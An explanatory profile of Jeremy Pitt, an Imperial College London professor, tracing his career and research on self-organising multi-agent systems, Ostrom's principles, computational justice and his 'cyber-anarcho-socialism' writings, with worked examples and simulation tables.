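# Jeremy Pitt, Professor of Intelligent and Self-Organising Systems at Imperial College London

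## Who is Jeremy Pitt, and what posts has he held?

Jeremy Pitt is a computer scientist at Imperial College London, where he holds the chair of Intelligent and Self-Organising Systems in the electrical engineering department. He studies how groups of computer programs, and groups of people and programs together, can make and change their own rules with nobody outside in charge. According to Imperial College London's *Lab Members*, he has researched and taught artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) for over 30 years. From 2018 to 2023 he edited IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, a magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body.

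In the chair's title, "intelligent" refers to programs that choose for themselves among the options open to them. "Self-organising" refers to groups that arrange their own structure and rules while they run, rather than following a design an engineer fixed beforehand, as is conventional. *Empowering the user*, Imperial Tech Foresight's notice for one of Pitt's talks, gives the practical aim: people depend on ever more complex technical systems, and engineers should build those systems so that users can organise themselves in ways that respect human values and serve larger goals, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

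### The vocabulary, in a village with one battery

Pitt's field has a small set of technical terms, and one example can illustrate them all. *Self-governing systems* (2025), which Pitt wrote with colleagues from his own department and from political science at Stanford University, includes eco-villages among its examples. Suppose such a village has twenty houses with solar panels and one large battery that they all share.

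Each house has a program that tracks the household's electricity use and decides when to draw charge. The program is an *agent* because it acts on its own towards goals, here a warm and lit house, and deals with other programs or with people. (Pitt and his co-authors sometimes call people agents too, and then call the programs "software agents".) The twenty programs together form a *multi-agent system*, a set of agents that must coordinate, compete or cooperate, often with no central controller. The battery is a *common-pool resource* because it is difficult to keep any one house off the shared wiring, and whatever charge one house takes is gone for the others.

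If every agent draws all it can at six in the evening, the battery is flat by seven. The village needs an *institution*, which in this field means a set of agreed rules for who may do what and how members can change the rules. One rule might cap what each house draws in the evening. Another might require fourteen of the twenty houses to agree before the cap changes. If the houses use that procedure to lower the cap in a dark December, the village is acting as a *self-organising system*, one whose members set and change its structure or rules while it runs. It is also a *socio-technical system*, in which people and software work together and affect each other's behaviour. The residents set the goals and override the programs when a room gets cold, and the programs' decisions affect when people cook and do their washing.

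Imperial describes Pitt's approach as "formal models of social processes using computational logic". He writes down a social practice, such as voting or sharing out a supply, as statements exact enough for a program to reason from. In the village, for example, a house that has used up its allowance might have no permission to draw more that day. A house that draws without permission would have broken a rule and might face a penalty. An agent that holds these statements and a log of the day's events can work out what every house may do at that moment. The villagers can then change a rule without rewriting the program that applies it.

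Pitt and his co-authors call rules like the cap on evening use "conventional" and stress that members can break them. The thickness of the cable, by contrast, limits the current whatever anybody has agreed. Members sometimes have to break a rule to show that it needs changing.

Goals are likely to clash in such systems, even when nobody is behaving badly. The 2025 paper gives the example of a data centre where one agent switches processors on to get through as much work as possible, while another switches them off to save energy. A similar energy-saving agent in charge of a shared office would clash with staff who turn the lights and heating back on.

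In the same paper, Pitt and his co-authors move from self-organising to *self-governing* systems. Their earlier work dealt with assigning roles and with choosing, changing and applying rules. The newer term adds the question of who acquires, exercises and hands over the power to decide, in a system where people and software share that power and no outside body controls either. They define self-governance to cover both operational decisions, such as how much charge house nine gets tonight, and constitutional ones, such as who can vote on the cap. They do not resolve the worry that the software in such a village might act as a proxy for somebody elsewhere instead of working for the residents.

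### From a doctorate in computing to a chair in engineering

Pitt received his PhD in computer science from Imperial's Department of Computing in 1991. In 1996 he became a lecturer in the college's Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering, where he is now a professor. Both dates come from his biography on the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine website. Neither that biography nor the later ones list his first degree, his thesis title or any post between the doctorate and the lectureship.

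Jim Cunningham, a colleague, has a list of his own papers, *Cunningham, Jim*, that gives some indirect evidence about the missing years. It includes *Grammars, Deductive Systems, and Parsing*, a 1992 research report that he and Pitt wrote for the Department of Computing. It also includes two 1992 papers they wrote with other co-authors. One was about using automated reasoning to understand natural language, and the other was about proving theorems by "tableau", in which a program assumes that a statement is false and then shows that every line of consequences ends in a contradiction. Pitt was probably still working in or alongside his old department a year after his doctorate, but reports can appear after an author has moved on, and the list doesn't give job titles. The papers do show that he worked on logic and language early on, which most people wouldn't associate with electrical engineering.

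By the time of the magazine's undated biography, he was Reader in Intelligent Systems, a senior British academic rank just below professor, and Deputy Head of the Intelligent Systems and Networks Group, one of the department's research groups. The biography mentions a book he edited in 2012 but not another from 2014, so it may well date from between the two, though a short biography can omit a book for other reasons.

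None of Pitt's biographies gives the year he got his chair. In late 2017 the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology announced him as the next editor of its magazine and gave his title as Professor of Intelligent and Self-Organizing Systems. He was then still deputy head of the group. In a departmental news item, *Celebrating promotions for our academic staff in Electrical Engineering*, Emma Rainbow named the three people promoted to professor on 1 September 2016, and Pitt was not one of them. He either already had the chair by then or got it during the following year or so.

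He later stepped down as deputy head. Underline's *Jeremy Pitt*, a speaker profile on a site that hosts conference talks, describes him as holding that role "until recently" and as the magazine's editor since 2018. He must therefore have left the role between the announcement in late 2017 and the end of his editorship in 2023. The profile accompanies a talk with the same title as an article he co-wrote in 2021, so it probably dates from around then.

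### The Self-Governing Systems lab, and his position now

Pitt heads the small Self-Governing Systems lab at Imperial College London. The college lists three PhD candidates alongside him. Asimina Mertzani, who came from electrical and computer engineering and then applied machine learning, studies how people and AI together might give communities back some control as services and institutions go digital. Ciske Smit has a first degree in architecture and a master's in the transformation of city regions. She studies "digital polycentricity", roughly the use of digital systems to support many local centres of decision instead of one. Matthew Scott, an electrical engineer by training, works on "ethical platformisation", or how to build online platforms that strengthen the communities on them.

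The lab's page is undated, so some of the three may have finished their doctorates since. All three published the article *The Architecture of Re-Empowerment* with Pitt as recently as March 2025.

Pitt probably still holds the chair in 2026. The lab's page lists him as professor and head, and *Self-governing systems* carried his Imperial affiliation on 15 August 2025. Neither suggests that he has retired or moved. He stepped down as editor-in-chief at the end of 2023, but *Jeremy Pitt*, a profile on IEEE's video site, and other old biographies still say he "currently" holds that post.

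### Fellowships and memberships

Pitt is a Fellow of the British Computer Society (BCS), the UK's chartered professional body for computing, and of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a similar body for engineers. In both, Fellow is the highest ordinary grade of professional membership, for people with a substantial record in the field. Neither fellowship is a job, unlike most university research fellowships. He held both while he was a Reader, before he became a professor.

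Pitt's profile on the video site lists him as a "member of IEEE" and doesn't mention an IEEE fellowship, which the organisation's board awards to a small number of people each year.

According to the older biography in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, he was also a Senior Member of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large US-based society for computer scientists. Senior Member is an intermediate grade, below Distinguished Member and Fellow. IEEE's later profile doesn't mention the ACM, perhaps because he let his membership lapse or because the profile is very short.

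### Teaching, publications and grants

In 2017 Pitt was teaching courses on artificial intelligence and on human-computer interaction. He also lectured on professional engineering, emphasising what the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology called "responsibility for ethical design".

Counts of Pitt's publications vary by date and by what they include. When he was a Reader, Pitt had published more than 150 refereed papers in journals, conferences and workshops. The page *Jeremy V. Pitt* in a database of computer-science authors lists at least 296 papers from 1990 to 2025. The page of the same name in dblp, a widely used computer science bibliography, numbered 97 journal items and 183 conference papers by the spring of 2025. It also lists his 2021 book, chapters in other people's books, and some preprints that duplicate conference papers already on the list.

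The 150 papers were peer-reviewed, but the larger totals also include editorials, introductions to special issues and even a news item, *Jeremy Pitt Appointed New Editor-in-Chief*, which dblp counts among the 97. The totals therefore don't show that his research output nearly doubled after he became a professor. dblp lists 49 journal items from the six years of his editorship, 39 of them in the magazine he was editing. Some of those 39 are full articles with several co-authors, but a large share are his own editorials. The conference papers are probably a better guide to his technical work, because computer science conferences review submissions much as journals do, and researchers in the field often publish their main results there.

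The only figure for Pitt's research funding comes from an old biography, written when he was a Reader. By then he had received £5 million from more than 30 grants, roughly £160,000 a grant, and most of the grants came from British and European public agencies. The total excludes later grants, and there is no breakdown of how much was for Pitt's own group and how much for partners on shared projects.

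## What has he worked on, and with whom?

Pitt began by proving theorems, and over about twenty years he came to use the same kind of logic to write rules for groups of programs. Most of his changes of direction in that time came when he changed collaborators, which he did several times.

### From theorem proving to messages between programs

Pitt first worked with Jim Cunningham, on parsing and tableau proofs, in the early 1990s. He continued to work on logic for some time afterwards. In 1998 he and four co-authors, including the logician Dov Gabbay, presented WinKE, a program for teaching students formal reasoning.

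Abe Mamdani, an engineer at Imperial, turned him towards communication. Mamdani had made his name in the 1970s by controlling a steam engine with fuzzy logic, in which a description such as "hot" can be partly true. In the late 1990s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry body, was writing standards to let agents from different makers deal with one another. Its communication language defined a message by the sender's state of mind. To "inform" a neighbour that the village battery was full, an agent had to believe it was full and not believe that the neighbour already knew.

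Pitt and Mamdani objected that nobody outside an agent could check what it believes. A house's program is private, and the neighbours can't inspect it, so no test could tell an agent that follows the standard from one that lies. The dblp listing *Jeremy V. Pitt* includes three of their papers on agent communication languages from 1999 alone.

In one of the three, *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, they defined a message's meaning by its place in a conversation. If one agent requests charge, for example, the protocol might let the other agree, refuse or reply that it did not understand. Anyone with a record of the messages can check whether the reply was permitted. The agent's builder decides how it chooses among the permitted replies. This definition captures less of what a message means, since an agent can follow every rule about replies and still lie about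 the battery.

In 2001 Pitt, Mamdani and Patricia Charlton named the wider research programme in *The open agent society and its enemies*, after Karl Popper's book on the open society. In an open agent society, programs with different owners and conflicting goals can join and leave, so order has to depend on public rules.

### Capability, power and permission

Marek Sergot, a logician at Imperial, and Alexander Artikis, later at the Greek research centre Demokritos, provided a way to write such rules. They distinguished three everyday meanings of "can". An agent has physical capability if nothing stops it from acting. It has institutional power if the act counts under the rules and changes somebody's standing. It has permission if the act breaks no rule.

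Physical ability, power and permission are separate in the work on shared resources that followed. A stranger may be physically able to drain the battery, but a stranger's request for a share has no effect. The officer in charge of expulsions may have the power to expel any member, but permission to do so only once that member's penalties reach a set level. If the officer expels an innocent member anyway, the expulsion takes effect even though it breaks a rule. A program that doesn't distinguish power from permission can't represent that case, so it can't offer a remedy.

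Much of this work grew out of ALFEBIITE, a European project that Pitt managed in the early 2000s. Its full title refers to a logical framework for ethical behaviour in an economy where programs trade information. The project brought together computer scientists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and lawyers. In a 2015 article, Pitt and Artikis traced their later research on institutions to the project's exchanges with lawyers.

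### Ostrom's principles as a program

The political economist Elinor Ostrom spent years studying how communities manage shared resources such as water and pasture. Theorists expected people to ruin these resources, because each person gains by taking more. Ostrom found many groups that had avoided this with rules of their own, and others whose rules had failed. She identified eight principles that characterised the institutions that lasted. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Sustainability*, told summer-school students that a designer facing such a problem can supply good institutions instead of waiting for them to evolve.

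In 2012, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis expressed six of the eight principles in formal logic in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*. They used the Event Calculus, which Sergot had devised with Robert Kowalski in 1986, to specify which events make a fact true and which make it stop being true. For example, once the head of the institution declares the result of a vote to ration, "the allocation method is ration" becomes true.

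| Ostrom's principle | How the simulation handled it |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | The simulation fixes the members at the start; inspectors eliminate any outsider they catch taking resources |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | The head allocates by queue or by equal ration |
| 3. Members help change the rules | Members vote on queue or ration at every step |
| 4. Accountable monitoring | A member inspects 1% or 10% of the others, at the pool's expense |
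| 5. Graduated sanctions | An offender cannot ask for resources for 5 steps, then 10, then 15; a further offence means expulsion |
| 6. Cheap dispute resolution | An appeal succeeds if the member has had no report against it in the previous 30 steps |
| 7. No outside interference | The simulation contains no outside authority |
| 8. Institutions within institutions | The authors left this for later work |

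The simulation had 120 agents, 100 of them members. The pool held at most 10,000 units and refilled at a rate that changed every 50 steps, so lean periods followed good ones. Members asked for units in nine steps out of ten, and for 50 units on average. Half the members could be cheats, who took up to 20% more than their allocation, and in some runs 5% of members took too much or too little by accident. Half the outsiders stole in every run. An institution ended when its pool ran dry or its last member left. Each set-up ran 100 times, and the results were the total units agents drew over an institution's lifetime, excluding those used for monitoring. The most they could have drawn in 500 steps was about 2,002,000 units.

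| Members | Principles in force | Total drawn (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 1 | 597 |
| | 1–2 | 780 |
| | 1–3 | 1,993 |
| | 1–4, light monitoring | 1,829 |
| | 1–4, heavy monitoring | 405 |
| Half cheat | 1–3 | 606 |
| | 1–4, light monitoring | 734 |
| | 1–4, heavy monitoring | 1,306 |
| Half cheat, some also err | 1–3 | 765 |
| | 1–4 | 1,000 |
| | 1–5 | 1,537 |
| | 1–6 | 1,581 |

When members were honest, the first three principles were enough for every institution to survive and come within half a percent of the maximum. When some members cheated or broke rules by accident, four-fifths of the institutions using those principles collapsed before step 140. Adding only monitoring saved most pools but not their membership, because a first offence meant expulsion and honest members made mistakes. Adding graduated sanctions prevented all the collapses. Adding appeals then kept more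 members in, but a few pools ran dry early because some deliberate cheats won their appeals.

Heavy monitoring of honest members was the worst policy because ten inspections at 50 units apiece used 500 units each step, about a ninth of what the members requested in total. Every pool was empty before step 150. Where half the members cheated, the same monitoring more than doubled the total drawn.

The authors concluded that the principles are "necessary and sufficient" for institutions that last, but that claim is too strong. Of the six principles they tested, the fourth did harm when members were honest, and the sixth was not necessary for survival, since no pool ran dry under the first five alone.

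The jump from 780 to 1,993 when members voted may come more from deciding often than from deciding together. Members voted on queue or ration at every step, whereas the outside party that otherwise decided for them used the same reasoning only once every 50 steps. Voting also used no resources in the simulation, and Pitt and colleagues name as a limitation that they left out the resources needed to change rules.

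David Bollier, who writes about commons and is from outside computer science, welcomed the work in *Applying Ostrom's Guidelines to the Design of Software Platforms* and regretted that a paywall kept it from most readers. Two years later, he, Pitt and the computer scientist Ada Diaconescu introduced a magazine section on technology for collective action.

### Computational justice and Rescher's claims

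A shared pool of resources can last and still be unfair. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013) proposed a research programme on this problem in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*. The aim of computational justice, as they called it, is to express ideas of fairness as rules that a program can apply and check. They distinguished five kinds of justice: natural (having a say), distributive (who gets what), retributive (how to punish), procedural (whether a procedure does its job at a reasonable cost) and interactional (how those in charge treat and inform everyone else).

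For their work on distributive justice, Pitt and his colleagues drew on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who in 1966 listed seven grounds on which people have claimed a share: equality, need, productive contribution, effort, social usefulness, supply and demand, and merit. Rescher thought that each was inadequate alone, and that to divide something fairly, people have to identify which claims are legitimate in the case at hand and reconcile them when they conflict. Pitt, Dídac Busquets and Sam Macbeth published the main study in 2014, after a 2012 conference paper with Schaumeier.

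The setting is a repeated game. In each round, an agent needs more resources than it has. It puts some into a common pool, asks for a share, receives an allocation and then takes resources from the pool, possibly more than it was allocated. Its satisfaction, a number between 0 and 1, moves part of the way towards 1 when it gets at least what it asked for and falls by a fixed proportion when it does not. An agent whose satisfaction stays below a threshold for several rounds leaves for good.

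Eight formulas represent the claims, three of them for kinds of equality, and each formula ranks all the agents. Merit has no formula because it had no meaning in the game. Equality puts the agent with the lowest average allocation first, and contribution puts the largest average contributor first. Surprisingly, need favours agents that have asked for less on average, probably because nobody can check real need and the opposite rule would reward exaggeration.

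The rankings become points by a Borda count, a voting method in which first place among three earns 3 points, second 2 and third 1. An agent's score is the weighted sum

B(a) = w₁B₁(a) + w₂B₂(a) + … + wₙBₙ(a),

where Bᵢ(a) is the points that claim i gives agent a and wᵢ is that claim's weight. The head goes down the list by score and meets requests in full until the pool runs out.

Here is an illustration with three houses, three claims and equal weights of one third. The rankings match a teaching example from Pitt and Mertzani's *Distributive Justice* (2024), but the houses and kilowatt-hours are invented.

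| House | Average received | Average asked | Average put in | Points: equality, need, contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 1.67 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1, 3, 2 | 2.00 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |

Suppose the battery holds 10 kWh tonight and households A, B and C ask for 7, 4 and 6 kWh. C comes first and gets 6, B gets the remaining 4, and A gets nothing.

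The houses then vote on the claims. Each house prefers the claims that ranked it higher and splits the points between claims that ranked it equally. Equality receives 5.5 points, need 6 and contribution 6.5. The average is 6, so equality loses weight, need keeps its weight and contribution gains. House A is already in the dark, and the only claim in its favour now counts for less. The full model partly protects House A by using three equality formulas. If all three ranked the houses as above and every formula counted the same, A and C would tie on 11 points, with B on 8.

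To measure fairness, the researchers divided each agent's total allocation by its total demand and computed the Gini index of these fractions, which is 0 when they are all equal. They compared self-adjusted weights with fixed weights and rationing, and the lecture adds random allocation. Only the self-adjusted weights kept the group together while benefiting the agents that followed the rules. These weights were also fairer than fixed weights or rationing, and rule-following agents preferred groups that used them. Single rounds were often quite unfair, as with house A, but the totals evened out.

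The Gini result depends on using equality as the test of success, although Rescher's point was that equality is one claim among several. The measure also treats stated demands as real, so an agent that exaggerates its demands looks badly treated. Pitt and Mertzani tell students that a fair way to divide things exists, provided everyone agrees on the claims and how to adapt them, which is a large condition. They add that fairness is "also a subjective experience".

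Other researchers have also used the idea. In 2025, Ospina and Sánchez proposed a computational justice model for ad hoc networks, in which devices connect directly to each other without a central controller.

### What the simulations can show about people

Simulations like these can show that a precisely stated set of rules leads to a certain outcome when agents behave in a certain way, but not that people behave that way. They are useful for finding interactions that are hard to spot by reading the rules, such as monitoring that uses up the resource it is meant to protect.

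In one of the experiments on natural justice, agents that began with a 20% chance of following the rules eventually formed groups in which nearly everyone did. But the researchers had programmed each agent to become more compliant when most of its group complied and less compliant otherwise. Fieldwork would be needed to find out whether villagers behave the same way. The 2012 simulation was also simpler than real life, because the monitor never made a mistake and somebody always filled the posts of head, gatekeeper and monitor, whereas real committees struggle to fill such posts.

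Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis answer that they study artificial societies and do not try to model human ones from real-world data. They borrow a theory about people to build better software. The evidence about people comes from Ostrom, and a later review of the field studies supported her principles with small refinements. Their answer is fair for programs sharing a computer network, but weaker for water and electricity, which they name as applications, because residents can ignore the software.

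Lewis and Ekárt point out in *Social and Asocial Learning in Collective Action Problems* that software agents in open systems often learn how to act in pursuit of their own goals, so their behaviour may change. They studied how this learning interacts with electronic institutions.

From 2014, Pitt took a step towards human subjects by developing Social Mpower with Aikaterini Bourazeri, a game about community energy with people as the players. The game tests whether people understand a shared system and respond to it, but players face no real hardship if they run out of power.

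### Ober and the problem of who is in charge

In the 2012 model, members could vote on how to share the pool, but the head's position was fixed, and there were no constitutional rules about who may decide how decisions are made. Josiah Ober, a political scientist and historian of ancient Athens at Stanford, had a theory for that constitutional level. His theory of Basic Democracy sets out what a group needs, at minimum, to govern itself without a master, before anyone adds liberal rights or a fuller theory of justice. Pitt and Ober applied it to the design of self-organising systems in *Democracy by Design* (2018).

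Ober's work on Athens also gave Pitt an interest in how groups use what their members know. Pitt and Diaconescu (2017), in *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources*, had argued that a community full of connected devices shares two commons, its resources and its knowledge, and that Ostrom's principles can govern both. The abstract of *Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation*, a 2019 article by David Burth Kurka, Pitt and Ober, describes a dilemma for designers. Communities that run on rules need to change them as their values change, so a designer must leave them enough freedom to do so without letting the system fall apart. Kurka, Pitt and Ober looked to Athenian practice for a solution.

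In 2023 Asimina Mertzani, Ober and Pitt published Θ-learning, an algorithm for what their title calls "the self-organisation of collective self-governance". In this work a group has to organise its own arrangements for governing, whereas the 2012 agents chose between two ways of sharing a pool.

### The recent work with Mertzani, Scott and Smit

Pitt has written most of his latest papers with the three doctoral researchers in his lab. Mertzani works on social influence (how agents decide whom to listen to) and on machine learning guided by it. Matthew Scott has simulated groups that must cooperate to survive and measured leadership in them. Ciske Smit has written with Pitt on power and labour in digital society. All four wrote *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (2024) with Stefan Sarkadi. The paper draws on Pitt's work on norms with Artikis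 and Sergot, and on the Ostrom axioms, Basic Democracy and Θ-learning.

The lab has also begun to build software for people to use. In *A Full-Stack Platform Architecture for Self-Organised Social Coordination* (July 2025), Scott and Pitt describe PlatformOcean, an open-source system that lets a community set up its own online platform. They compare it with WhatsApp, where every message passes through the company's servers. In PlatformOcean, a central server distributes the software, but messages go through a machine the community chooses, such as a desktop computer, a rented cloud server or a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card.

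A new platform does little more than register users and store and relay data. Its functions come from plugins, small programs that outside developers write and upload to the central server, or "meta-platform". A community adds the plugins it wants, and another community can copy the result. Each message identifies its sender and plugin, and the local server passes it to everyone connected. Scott and Pitt built two trial cases, one for people who regularly play sport together and one for group study.

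The design makes it harder for a company to buy out or lock in a community, because the community keeps its data on its own machine. Some central control remains, since somebody must still run the meta-platform and decide what to do about a malicious plugin. The design also doesn't come with the institutions from the earlier work built in. In the published joining procedure, a newcomer who finds the platform and enters a name and password not already registered gets an account without a gatekeeper's approval or a vote.

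## What do his books argue?

Pitt has edited two collections of chapters by other people and written one book. All three concern who decides how a computer system treats the people who depend on it. In the edited books, from 2012 and 2014, engineers make most of these decisions. By 2021, Pitt wanted the members of a system to write its rules themselves.

### The two edited books

*This Pervasive Day* (2012) examines what happens when sensors and networked computers fill people's clothes, homes and streets and adapt to what they detect. For example, if a shirt measures its wearer's heart rate and blood pressure, a remote AI program that detects a problem might alert a doctor, but it might also alert an actuary, who tells an insurer, who tells the wearer's employer.

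The title plays on Ira Levin's 1970 novel *This Perfect Day*, in which a central computer called UniComp runs the world and people need its permission for almost everything. In his introduction, Pitt reviews UniComp under four headings (construction, interaction, functionality and infrastructure) before turning to the present.

Twelve chapters by specialists follow. Ricardo Chavarriaga and José del R. Millán wrote about controlling computers with brain signals, Simon Dobson and Aaron Quigley about healthcare, and Jenny Tillotson about technology that releases scent. Nikola Serbedzija's examples include a music player that responds to mood and a car that acts as co-driver. The longest chapter, by Katina Michael and M. G. Michael, is about microchip implants.

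Several contributors had tried out the themes at a conference the year before. *Heaven and Hell* (Paechter, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) describes a debate there in which each speaker set out a "user heaven" and a "user hell". Pitt argued for *design contractualism*, in which designers make moral judgements and encode them in the system. He reasoned that a privacy model is worthless if the developers don't respect the unwritten social contract behind it. That is true, but his approach leaves users dependent on the designer's conscience, with no obvious way to change a judgement they dislike.

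Besides the introduction, Pitt wrote one chapter of the 2012 book, "When the Battlefield Robots Come Home From War", with Ken Wahren. It is about military robots in civilian life. Such robots are a hard case for design contractualism, since civilians have not agreed to the judgements a designer made for a war zone.

*The Computer After Me: Awareness and Self-Awareness in Autonomic Systems* (2014, or 2015 in some library catalogues) is about computers that run without an operator. The book starts from the concern that such computers, which may be acceptable for controlling traffic lights, had also begun to influence legal rulings and decisions about who is fit for work and who gets disability benefits. Autonomic systems manage themselves, for example by repairing their own faults. An "aware" system has information about its surroundings and the people in them, and a "self-aware" one also has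 information about itself, but neither has to be conscious.

The title has three meanings: the next generation of computers, computers that pass judgement on "me", and computers with a "me" of their own. The book's eighteen chapters broadly follow these meanings. After an introduction, five chapters cover subjects such as self-healing software, the next seven cover homes, electricity grids, norms and surveillance, and the last five cover self-aware machines. One of the last five presents internal models as a way to make robots safer. A robot with such a model can simulate an action before taking it, and reject the action if it would hurt somebody. Another chapter is about responsibility for autonomous weapons.

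The chapter closest to Pitt's own research is on collective awareness and "the new institution science". He and Andrzej Nowak, a frequent co-author, also wrote about collective awareness that year in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. They compared it to hunger, which comes from inside the body, rather than to sight. In the village with one battery, collective awareness would be the residents' shared sense that the village is running short. They would need that sense before they thought of using their rules to lower the evening cap.

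Pitt has also co-edited four volumes of conference and workshop proceedings on multi-agent systems, from ESAW 2003, OAMAS 2008, COIN 2010 and PRIMA 2014.

### The 2021 textbook, from game theory to self-government

Pitt's own book is *Self-Organising Multi-Agent Systems* (2021), subtitled *Algorithmic Foundations of Cyber-Anarcho-Socialism*. It is a 400-page textbook for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates in computer science and AI. Pitt aims to turn theories from economics and politics into rules that a program can execute. The publisher calls the hoped-for result "planned emergence". The designer chooses rules for individual members so that the group achieves something no single rule provides, such as a lasting supply of a resource.

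The first part, Foundations, has a chapter each on multi-agent systems and self-organising systems. The second, Strategic Interaction, begins with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An invented case from the village shows why a book on self-government needs it. Each of the twenty houses has one unit of spare charge, worth 1 if the house keeps it. A unit put into the shared battery is worth 2 in total, split evenly among all twenty. If cᵢ is 1 when house i contributes and 0 when it doesn't, the house's payoff is

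uᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) + (2/20)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c₂₀).

A house that contributes its unit gets back only 0.1 from it, so a selfish house keeps the unit whatever the others do. If every house does this, each ends up with 1, whereas each would have 2 if all had contributed. But a house that kept its unit while the other nineteen contributed would have 2.9, so a promise to contribute isn't enough.

The houses could vote for a rule, which is the business of the next chapter, on social choice theory. Suppose they have to choose between sharing charge by queue, by equal ration or by need, and rank the options like this:

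| Houses | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Queue | Ration | Need |
| 7 | Need | Ration | Queue |
| 5 | Ration | Need | Queue |

If the village counts only first choices, queue wins with 8 votes. If it holds a run-off between the top two, the five houses that ranked ration first switch to need, which beats queue by 12 to 8. If it gives 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, ration wins with 45 points to 39 for need and 36 for queue. The ballots are the same each time, so whoever chooses the counting method can choose the winner. Pitt had worked on this problem long before the book, in publications including a 2006 article on voting in multi-agent systems and a 2008 paper with Hugo Carr on groups of agents that adapt their voting rules.

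Losers may dispute a count or a penalty that follows from it. The third chapter in this part covers alternative dispute resolution, which means settling disputes by negotiation, mediation or arbitration instead of in court. Pitt had published on that too, in 2007, for online-only organisations.

The chapter on Ostrom's institutions comes last in the part, which makes sense because her principles rely on voting and dispute resolution. Game theory also helps set the penalties. In the battery example, a house gains 0.9 by holding back its unit. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the penalty has to exceed 9 for contributing to be in the house's own interest.

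However, penalties can keep a bad arrangement going as easily as a good one. The third part, Social Interaction, therefore covers what members value and know. It starts with computational justice, the work on fairness that grew out of Rescher's list of claims, followed by a chapter on "artificial social construction". Socially constructed things, such as money, trust or the office of monitor, exist because people treat them as existing, and software agents need some equivalent if they are to share an institution. The next chapter covers knowledge aggregation, which means combining what different members know. One villager may understand the battery and another the weather, but a simple majority vote gives neither extra weight on the subject they know best.

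The book ends with algorithmic self-governance, by which Pitt means nearly the opposite of government by algorithm. In *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, Pitt and Diaconescu had proposed Ostrom's principles as a template for internet applications that help groups organise and manage themselves.

Imperial College London lists three problems of self-government in its description of a related ten-lecture course that Pitt and Mertzani taught in Athens in July 2024. The "iron law of oligarchy" is the tendency of organisations to end up under the control of a few insiders. Path dependency means that early choices limit later ones. The "paradox of self-amendment" arises when a group uses its rule for changing rules to change that same rule. For example, if fourteen of the twenty houses must agree to any change, fourteen might vote to require only eleven in future. The old rule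 would then have authorised a rule that contradicts it. In 2013 Pitt and three co-authors studied agents playing Nomic, a game in which the players' moves change the rules.

### What cyber-anarcho-socialism means

Pitt explained his subtitle in March 2022 in *The Principles of Cyber–Anarcho–Socialism*, an essay in the magazine he was then editing. He begins with five conditions that he thinks any working democracy needs:

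- *Civic dignity* means that citizens accept one another as equals whose contributions to public debate and action are worth having. Politicians damage it when they humiliate people, treat them like children or trick them into decisions. Pitt's examples of trickery are the Athenian expedition to Sicily and the 2016 Brexit referendum.
- *Confluent values* are shared values so closely linked that weakening one weakens the others. Pitt takes three from Ober: security, prosperity and the avoidance of tyranny.
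- *Epistemic diversity* means that the knowledge a society needs lies scattered among many people, unevenly and sometimes in contradictory pieces, so no central authority can gather it all.
- *Accessible education* lets later generations understand and run institutions whose rules they had no part in making. It has to be open to everyone.
- *Legitimate consent* is informed, meaningful and revocable. People must be able to protest when practice departs from the group's values, and to leave.

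The definition of dignity applies to citizens but doesn't specify who counts as one. Pitt cites the nearly 200 years of Athenian democracy in his discussion of education, but Athens denied political rights to women, slaves and resident foreigners. The village has the same problem if some houses have tenants and only owners can vote. The right to leave is also less useful when a resource is hard to replace. A house that stops using the village battery may have nowhere else to store its power.

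Pitt is a socialist, but he relies on Friedrich Hayek for his argument about epistemic diversity. Hayek argued that knowledge is scattered, and used this to defend markets, in which prices carry information that no planner could collect. Pitt accepts this objection to central planning, but looks to democratic deliberation and local decisions to do much of what Hayek left to prices. The essay doesn't compare the two approaches, so it leaves open whether Pitt's would work as well.

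Pitt thinks all five conditions are under threat, partly because social media companies tune their platforms to capture attention. He proposes a "calculated technology of self-determination" in place of the "calculated technology of subjection" that Michel Foucault described, and sets out ten principles for designing it. The principles apply to groups of software agents, people, or both, which is why the name includes "cyber".

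He uses "anarchy" to mean the absence of a ruler. There are still rules, but there should be "no rules that cannot justify themselves". He combines this with respect for the rule of law, which he calls a "trick of the mind". Members treat their constitution as an outside authority although they wrote it, can amend it and have only one another to enforce it. He argues that power should be spread across many centres, with each decision taken as close as possible to the people it affects.

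The "socialism" concerns ownership. Pitt doesn't object to personal property, and objects to private property only when a group needs the thing owned to function well. He puts the online means of organising people in that category. For example, software for arranging meetings, conferences or charitable giving could be a non-profit public service held in trust, with no advertising or data collection. He also wants to replace an economic system that runs on surveillance, rents and social media influence, but he says much less about how the alternative would work.

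Other principles concern mutual dependence and "othering", the habit of treating opponents as less than people. The only alternative he discusses at any length is the status quo, which he illustrates with a ruler who grows more reckless each time he escapes accountability. He briefly calls for regulation of social media but doesn't ask how much of the problem ordinary regulation would solve.

### Does the programme need the label?

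Most of Pitt's technical work doesn't depend on anarchism or socialism. A company could use the voting, inspection and penalty rules from the Ostrom simulation to share processors among programs in its own data centre, and the rules would work the same way whoever owned it. Anarchism in Pitt's sense does have a technical counterpart, a system with no central controller. But socialism has no counterpart in the simulations of shared pools, because they didn't compare communal with private ownership.

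The label matters more when the members are people. Suppose a landlord installs the village's software and lets tenants vote on the evening cap, but keeps the right to sell the battery. The village still organises itself in a limited sense, but it falls short of the 2022 principles because one person owns something the whole group needs. Without a principle like this, a landlord or employer could use Pitt's methods simply to make a group easier to manage.

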